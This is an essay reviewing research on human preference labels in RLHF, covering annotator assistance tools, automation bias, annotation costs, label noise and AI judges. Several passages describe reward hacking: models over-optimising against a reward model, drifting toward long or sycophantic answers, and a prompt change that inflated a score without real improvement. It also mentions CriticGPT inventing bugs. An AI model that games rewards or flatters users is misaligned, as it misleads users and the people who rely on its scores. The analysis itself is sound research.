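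CriticGPT is a model from OpenAI, introduced in 2024, that reviews code. For naturally occurring mistakes in code written by ChatGPT, reviewers preferred its critiques to those of human contractors 63 per cent of the time. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead an annotator who would otherwise have judged the code correctly. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer that didn't exist.

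Other tools make answers easier to compare without rating them. DxHF, an interface that Danqing Shi and colleagues presented in 2025, splits two answers into separate claims and links similar ones. In a study with 160 people, it improved the accuracy of their choices by an average of 5 per cent and added 18 seconds to each comparison. An interface like this might be particularly useful for the ends of long answers, which annotators often skip.

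In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared different kinds of help for people checking facts in a model's output. An assistant improved accuracy, but people relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

This fits fairly well with Rosenthal and Dey's earlier work, which also found that context helped people. In both studies, showing the machine's confidence seems to have been a mistake. The studies differ over whether people should see the machine's answer. One reason may be that, as the table above suggests, a displayed answer can raise average accuracy while making people worse at catching the machine's errors.

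### Checking an AI's figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, looked more closely at what people do with suggested answers. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The interface attributed every figure to "the AI", although the researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors themselves. Each person checked ten figures, but only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

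People handled about two thirds of the figures correctly. They caught 82 per cent of typing errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category. But they caught only 31 per cent of figures that broke a rule in the instructions. They could also be too suspicious, and only 21 per cent accepted a figure for BlackBerry that was correct for a technical reason few people would know.

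Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the other participants, including fewer correct ones, and missed more errors. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68 per cent against 66), but there was no clear difference after the researchers allowed for factors such as age and time spent. The paper presents the drop in rejections and the missed errors as a warning, and this does look like people avoiding work.

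This result still complicates efforts to get richer feedback. Annotators may criticise less if they have to fix whatever they criticise, which is another reason to make corrections optional.

Two other changes had little effect: a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants, and whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. Beck and colleagues had expected the second to affect people's view of the AI for the rest of the task.

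People's attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 participants had answered survey questions about AI and automation a week earlier, and those with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate, mainly because they let fewer errors through. Beck and colleagues conclude that it matters who checks a machine's work, even when there is a right answer.

Seeing what the model is doing probably does improve people's feedback, but the experiment's design favoured sceptics. Suppose a sceptic catches 75 per cent of wrong figures but also rejects 30 per cent of correct ones, while a more trusting person catches 65 per cent and rejects 20 per cent. When four figures in seven are wrong, the sceptic is right 73 per cent of the time and the trusting person 71 per cent. When only one in twenty is wrong, the sceptic is right 70 per cent of the time and the trusting person 79 per cent. A developer with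 a fairly accurate assistant might therefore get more accurate labels overall from the people who did worse in this experiment, though sceptics would still catch more of the assistant's errors.

The experiment also can't show that the AI label made people more trusting, because every figure carried it. Testing that would require attributing the same figures to a human colleague and seeing whether people accepted fewer of them. There was no group without suggestions, so we don't know how many errors people would have made on their own.

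The wider research that Beck and colleagues review is mixed. Some studies find that people rely too much on automated advice, particularly when they see a system's strengths before its weaknesses. Others find that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it does better than humans overall. There is also evidence that people rely more on a suggestion when they are short of time, as annotators often are, and that a misleading explanation can make them do worse even when the suggestion is correct. The last finding is particularly relevant to critiques that describe imaginary bugs.

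Errors that people make after seeing a suggestion also tend to be more systematic than the errors they make alone, so collecting more labels won't remove them.

### Help with an answer or a view of the learner?

Sophie's glances and CriticGPT's critiques both give people more information before they respond, but about different things. The glances showed players what Sophie might do next and when she needed help, whereas a critique describes what may be wrong with one piece of code. An annotator can use it to judge the code more accurately without learning how the model usually behaves or what the label will change.

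The older experiments didn't always separate the effect of seeing what the system had learned from the effect of being shown an answer. When Rosenthal and Dey's system displayed its prediction, people could see what it had learned, but they could also copy the answer, so the increase in accuracy may have come entirely from copying. The results for Sophie and Leonardo are better evidence that seeing the learner's state is useful, because neither of them suggested a right answer. But their teachers were guiding a learner in real time, and a well-timed suggestion has no obvious equivalent for someone ranking a batch of finished answers.

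This lesson therefore doesn't count as a rediscovery. By 2017 researchers had documented that people give different feedback when they can see a learner's state, but published RLHF protocols mostly don't show it. There is no good evidence that hiding it has made preference labels worse, and there is a strong argument that hiding the reward model's own choice makes them better. AI assistance addresses a different problem, that some answers are too hard for people to check unaided. Its main risk had a precedent, though largely in survey research. Beck and colleagues took their framework from work on people who check how someone else has coded a survey answer and may accept the existing code too readily.

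Much of the conflict between informing annotators and keeping their judgments independent comes from showing them information too early. An annotator could choose an answer first, then see a critique or the reward model's choice, and then revise their own choice if they wanted to. Stiennon and colleagues similarly had annotators write down what a summary seemed to mean before reading the original post.

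Asking annotators to choose both before and after they see the machine's help takes longer, and some will stick to their first choice out of pride. But the developer gets an independent label as well as an informed one, and can compare the two on pairs where experts have already settled which answer is better. If annotators mostly switch to the better answer, the help is working. If they switch to whatever the machine preferred, even when it was wrong, the developer should train on the first choice.

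## Why did some lessons fail to carry over, and what did that cost?

One explanation is that the two groups of researchers published in different places and used different terms, a problem Amershi and colleagues had warned about in 2014. A developer who wanted advice on preference labels in 2019 had little reason to read a journal on autonomous mental development or to search for "socially guided machine learning".

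Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. Christiano and colleagues cited MacGlashan's paper for its algorithm but didn't discuss the finding in its title. Lindner and El-Assady later connected the two fields explicitly, but published annotation protocols show little sign of having changed as a result.

### Little reason to look

The earlier studies gave engineers few numbers they could use. Sophie's Kitchen had 18 teachers and the drone study had 12. These studies showed that people overpraise a simulated robot or want to demonstrate a task, but someone planning to collect 50,000 text comparisons needs to know how much worse such tendencies will make the resulting model, and nobody had measured that. OpenAI's researchers got more relevant evidence from their own annotators in about a year.

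Researchers developing new algorithms could avoid annotators altogether. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues point out that user studies are difficult and expensive, so many researchers used games with a known score and had a program choose between behaviours in place of a person. The program always chose the higher-scoring behaviour, without the lapses that boredom causes in people. An algorithm could therefore outperform others in a published comparison without being any better at handling human feedback.

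RLHF also worked. People preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of the full-sized GPT-3, even though OpenAI hadn't modelled its annotators' fatigue or generosity. After that, collecting more comparisons must have looked like a better use of money than investigating the ones already collected.

Outsourcing probably made problems harder to notice, since a developer who receives labels in weekly batches doesn't see annotators getting tired. Secrecy is a weaker explanation, because it limits what outsiders can find out but isn't evidence that laboratories neglected anything.

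Some lessons may have failed to carry over mainly because the annotator's job had changed. Annotators who never watch a learner can't react to its progress, and comparing outputs cancels out an annotator's tendency to rate everything generously. Some findings about live teachers therefore no longer applied, or applied only in part.

### A robot that kept asking questions

One finding that applies in part comes from *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), in which 24 people taught simple concepts to Simon, a humanoid robot. A "house", for instance, was a pink triangle of any size above a square of any size or colour. The teacher put two paper shapes on a table and told Simon whether they made a house.

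Everyone taught Simon in four sessions, which differed in when he asked questions. In one session he asked none, and in another he asked about a new arrangement after every label. In a third he asked only when the teacher's examples were no longer informative, and in the fourth only when the teacher invited questions.

Good questions make this kind of learning fast. Once Simon has seen one house, there are $2^6 = 64$ possible rules, because any combination of its six features (the colour, shape and size of each piece) could be what makes it a house. Changing one feature and asking whether the result is still a house eliminates half of the remaining rules, so six good questions are enough. When Simon asked nothing, only 6 of the 24 teachers taught him the exact rule, and teachers tended to overestimate what he knew. In all three versions with questions, more teachers taught him the exact rule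 and they judged his knowledge more accurately. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because everyone taught without questions first.

The constant questions made teachers feel less in control than in the other sessions, and some complained of being bombarded. According to the 2014 review, some said they had turned their brain off or lost track of what they were teaching. One teacher found the session "really easy because I didn't have to think". When the teachers had to choose between the two versions with occasional questions, two thirds preferred the one where Simon asked only when invited.

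Still, the annoyance didn't make people uncooperative. They answered a larger share of Simon's questions when the questions were constant than when they were occasional, perhaps partly because more of the occasional ones were useless.

### What applies to someone paid to answer

Developers were right to set aside the complaint about control, because it mostly doesn't apply to RLHF. Annotators are hired to answer questions, and they have no lesson plan that a question could interrupt. Cakmak and colleagues themselves contrasted their live lessons with monotonous labelling. Letting InstructGPT's contractors decide when to take questions would have slowed the work and allowed them to avoid difficult comparisons.

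Annotators could still lose attention even though they are paid, and one who does can keep giving plausible answers for hours. Simon's teachers could test the robot and discover that it had learned the wrong thing, but annotators get no such reminder to concentrate.

However, the evidence for lost attention is thin. It comes from a few people's comments, and the teachers judged Simon's knowledge more accurately in the sessions with questions. The study gives developers a reason to check whether annotators are paying attention, but no estimate of how many aren't.

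### What the remedies would have cost

By 2020, developers could have run several of these checks with ordinary software. The costs in this table are rough, and the costs for repeats and comments depend on the made-up project described below it.

| Problem | Remedy | Extra cost | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent choices | Ask some questions twice | 2% more labels | None from repeats alone |
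| Decline during a shift | Record the time and order of labels | Almost nothing | None by itself |
| Decline during a shift | Breaks of 10 to 15 minutes | 20 to 33% more paid time | Crowdworkers stayed longer |
| Standards that change between batches | Repeat a fixed set of comparisons | A few labels per batch | OpenAI found no clear drift |
| Reasons missing from the label | Optional comment box | 2.5% more time | Better models in some later studies |

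Suppose a project collects 50,000 comparisons. Asking people to repeat 1,000 of them adds 2 per cent to the number of labels. If people make the same choice about 70 per cent of the time, those repeats measure that rate to within about 3 percentage points. If a comparison takes two minutes and annotators spend 30 seconds commenting on one in ten, the comment box adds 2.5 per cent to the time.

The estimate for breaks uses a schedule from *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a project in which people interpreted 3,000 Bangla memes. Annotators worked for 45 to 50 minutes and then had to rest for 10 to 15 minutes without looking at memes. The project also capped the work at about 40 to 50 memes a day, because annotators had said in a trial that they became less attentive beyond that point. The project had no comparison group that worked without breaks.

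As early as 2013, *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* tested short diversions as breaks for workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The breaks made workers more likely to continue when a batch took hours, but the study didn't establish a clear gain in accuracy.

Annotators' comments would have been less useful for training in 2020 than they are now. They would mainly have helped the researchers, as they helped Stiennon and colleagues, who let annotators explain their choices.

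*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) comes closest to measuring a benefit from checking consistency. It describes a training method that accounts for how consistent annotators are, and reports a significant improvement in how well the models matched people's preferences. It did not test whether the gain holds for larger models. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which covers monitoring and paying preference annotators, describes the relationship between annotation quality and later performance as unclear.

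### How much do a few wrong labels matter?

Correcting annotators' mistakes may not improve a model much if the mistakes are random. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) added errors to preference data for summaries and conversations. They treated a large reward model's choices as correct and trained a smaller language model directly on the corrupted choices. They measured success by how often the trained model's answers beat the untrained model's.

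When fewer than 30 per cent of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors reduced the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45 per cent of the labels were wrong.

InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. If each comparison had a right answer and annotators made independent mistakes, that agreement rate would imply an error rate of about 16 per cent, which is well within the range where errors do limited damage. Reducing the error rate to 11 per cent would probably have raised the win rate by less than 5 points. Other projects may have more to gain, since Gao, Alon and Metzler cite estimates that 19 to 37 per cent of crowdworkers' choices differ from a reference label, such as an expert's.

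There is also a limit to what better information can buy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each one to pick the best of many answers. A much larger reward model provided both the comparisons and the true scores. The highest true score they could reach grew roughly in line with

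$$\sqrt{\ln M}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons. On this curve, going from 100,000 comparisons to 200,000 brings only about a tenth of the improvement that came from going from 600 to 300,000. The curve kept roughly the same shape when random noise reversed a third of the labels, although that doesn't show how much reward the noise cost.

A remedy that made each label as useful as two would therefore have a modest effect on a large project. But because the curve is flat, a developer would also lose little by collecting fewer labels to fund the remedies. A developer who could afford 100,000 comparisons, and gave up 5 per cent of them to pay for repeats, would lose less than 1 per cent of that improvement. Giving up a quarter of them to pay for breaks would reduce it by about 4 per cent.

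All of this applies to random mistakes. Gao, Alon and Metzler tried three kinds of noise and found that they did similar harm, but none involved a systematic preference for, say, longer answers. The 16 per cent error rate for InstructGPT also excludes mistakes that annotators share.

### A labeller that never gets tired

Some failures, such as over-optimisation, would have occurred even with perfect annotators. Over-optimisation happens when a model's score from the reward model keeps rising after its real quality has started to fall.

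Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the truth and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred, so the labels didn't vary with fatigue or changing standards. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised language models against those smaller models.

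The true score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score continued to rise. When the method was to generate many answers and pick the one with the highest score, the true score closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, so it measures how far optimisation has gone. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5 and falls back to zero when $d$ is 5. More comparisons led to higher true scores and less over-optimisation, but whenever $\beta$ is above zero, optimising past a certain point lowers the true score.

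The researchers mostly attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may go on rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Ordinary random error in the scores doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores 2 points above average will then be only 1 point better than average, on average, but higher-scoring answers will still tend to be better.

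This is why the kind of error matters more than the amount. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the harm depends on how the errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. Errors cause trouble when they reward something the model can produce more of, such as length.

Dropping the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found similar behaviour in models trained directly on preferences. Knox, a co-author, knew the older field well, but better treatment of annotators couldn't fully solve this problem.

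Collecting new comparisons of the latest model's answers does help. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later work with a similar conclusion, that fresh feedback slows over-optimisation but each round helps less.

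Crayons users did much the same thing when they painted only the pixels the latest classifier had got wrong. Anthropic's weekly retraining was a slower version of that loop. Developers seem to have kept the part of interactive machine learning that helps most with over-optimisation, whether or not they learned it from that field.

### Which failures were avoidable?

OpenAI's 2019 summariser copied text from its source largely because of a failure in annotation. A comment box or a conversation with a few annotators might well have revealed the problem before training ended.

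It is harder to tell whether long answers resulted from neglecting earlier lessons, because the reward model that Singhal and colleagues studied had exaggerated a slight human preference for length. More careful annotators might have given clearer information about quality, but optimisation would still have exploited the reward model's errors.

The simulated experiments don't show precisely how much each cause contributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that they left out the gap between the labels people give and what those people really want. The experiments on noise and on the amount of data left it out too, because they also used a reward model in place of people. The best evidence that annotators' weaknesses matter little therefore comes from simulations in which no person labeled anything.

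### Replacing the annotator

Laboratories have since given much of the annotation work to language models, which solves some of the old problems outright. Having a model judge the same pair twice costs almost nothing, and its judgments need not get worse over thousands of comparisons.

AI judges aren't obviously more accurate than people. Gao, Alon and Metzler collected estimates that put the error rate on one set of test conversations at 15 to 34 per cent for AI judges and 19 to 37 per cent for people. On a dataset from Meta, AI judges were wrong about 41 per cent of the time. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that wrong labels are common whether people or models provide them.

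AI judges can inherit human biases too, because they learn from human writing and often from human preference labels, and they apply principles that people wrote. If annotators' choices have trained a judge to favor long or agreeable answers, the judge can pass that bias on to the next model without any person taking part. It is hard to say how often this happens, because judges may also develop biases that don't come from people.

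Relying on a single judge is the extreme case of a shared error. Under the formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk applied to annotators who share working conditions, a million labels with a correlation of 1 provide no more information than one label. One judge's labels aren't perfectly correlated in general, but they may be on a question such as whether flattery counts as helpful, and then asking the judge again won't correct a wrong answer.

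Rewards that a program can check don't depend on an annotator's mood or taste. But someone still has to decide what to check, and a score that only looks objective is easy to exploit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case in which a prompt change raised a score called rationale alignment from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by mimicking wording, without making the system more precise at finding defects.

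Ghafouri and colleagues accept that checkable rewards and synthetic data may make human preferences less important, but note that preferences are still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, where programs can't look up the right answer.

### How different could it have been?

The best argument that earlier attention to these findings would have changed a lot starts from the errors annotators share. Collecting more labels doesn't remove these errors, and training can turn a slight preference among annotators into a strong tendency in the model. Hiring annotators more carefully might not have helped, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in people's consistency. Repeating some questions would have revealed the inconsistency directly, for a few per cent of the budget.

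Preference datasets also stay in use for years, so an omission in 2020 or 2022 has lasting effects. Ghafouri and colleagues chose the two datasets they studied because in more widely used ones, the same person is rarely asked about the same output twice. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* had a similar problem with HelpSteer2, a public dataset that doesn't identify its annotators. It had to treat everyone listed first as one person, everyone listed second as another, and so on. Recording an anonymous number for each annotator would have avoided this at practically no cost.

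The argument that applying the earlier work would have changed little is also strong. By 2020 OpenAI was already using comparisons, detailed instructions and a check for drift. Random errors do limited damage at the rates its annotators probably had, and over-optimisation happens even when every label is right. The earlier work contained no warning about long, confident or flattering answers, so a developer who had read all of it could still have released a sycophantic chatbot. No one has shown that giving annotators breaks or repeating questions improves a large language model.

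On model quality, the second argument seems more convincing. If heeding the older studies had prevented anything, it would most likely have been an early failure such as the copying summariser, which OpenAI corrected within a year anyway. A large undetected bias could change this assessment, but finding one would require data that most projects didn't keep or publish.

The harm to research is clearer. People outside the laboratories still can't tell whether annotators' choices get worse during the day, although developers could have cheaply kept and published the records needed to check this in 2020.
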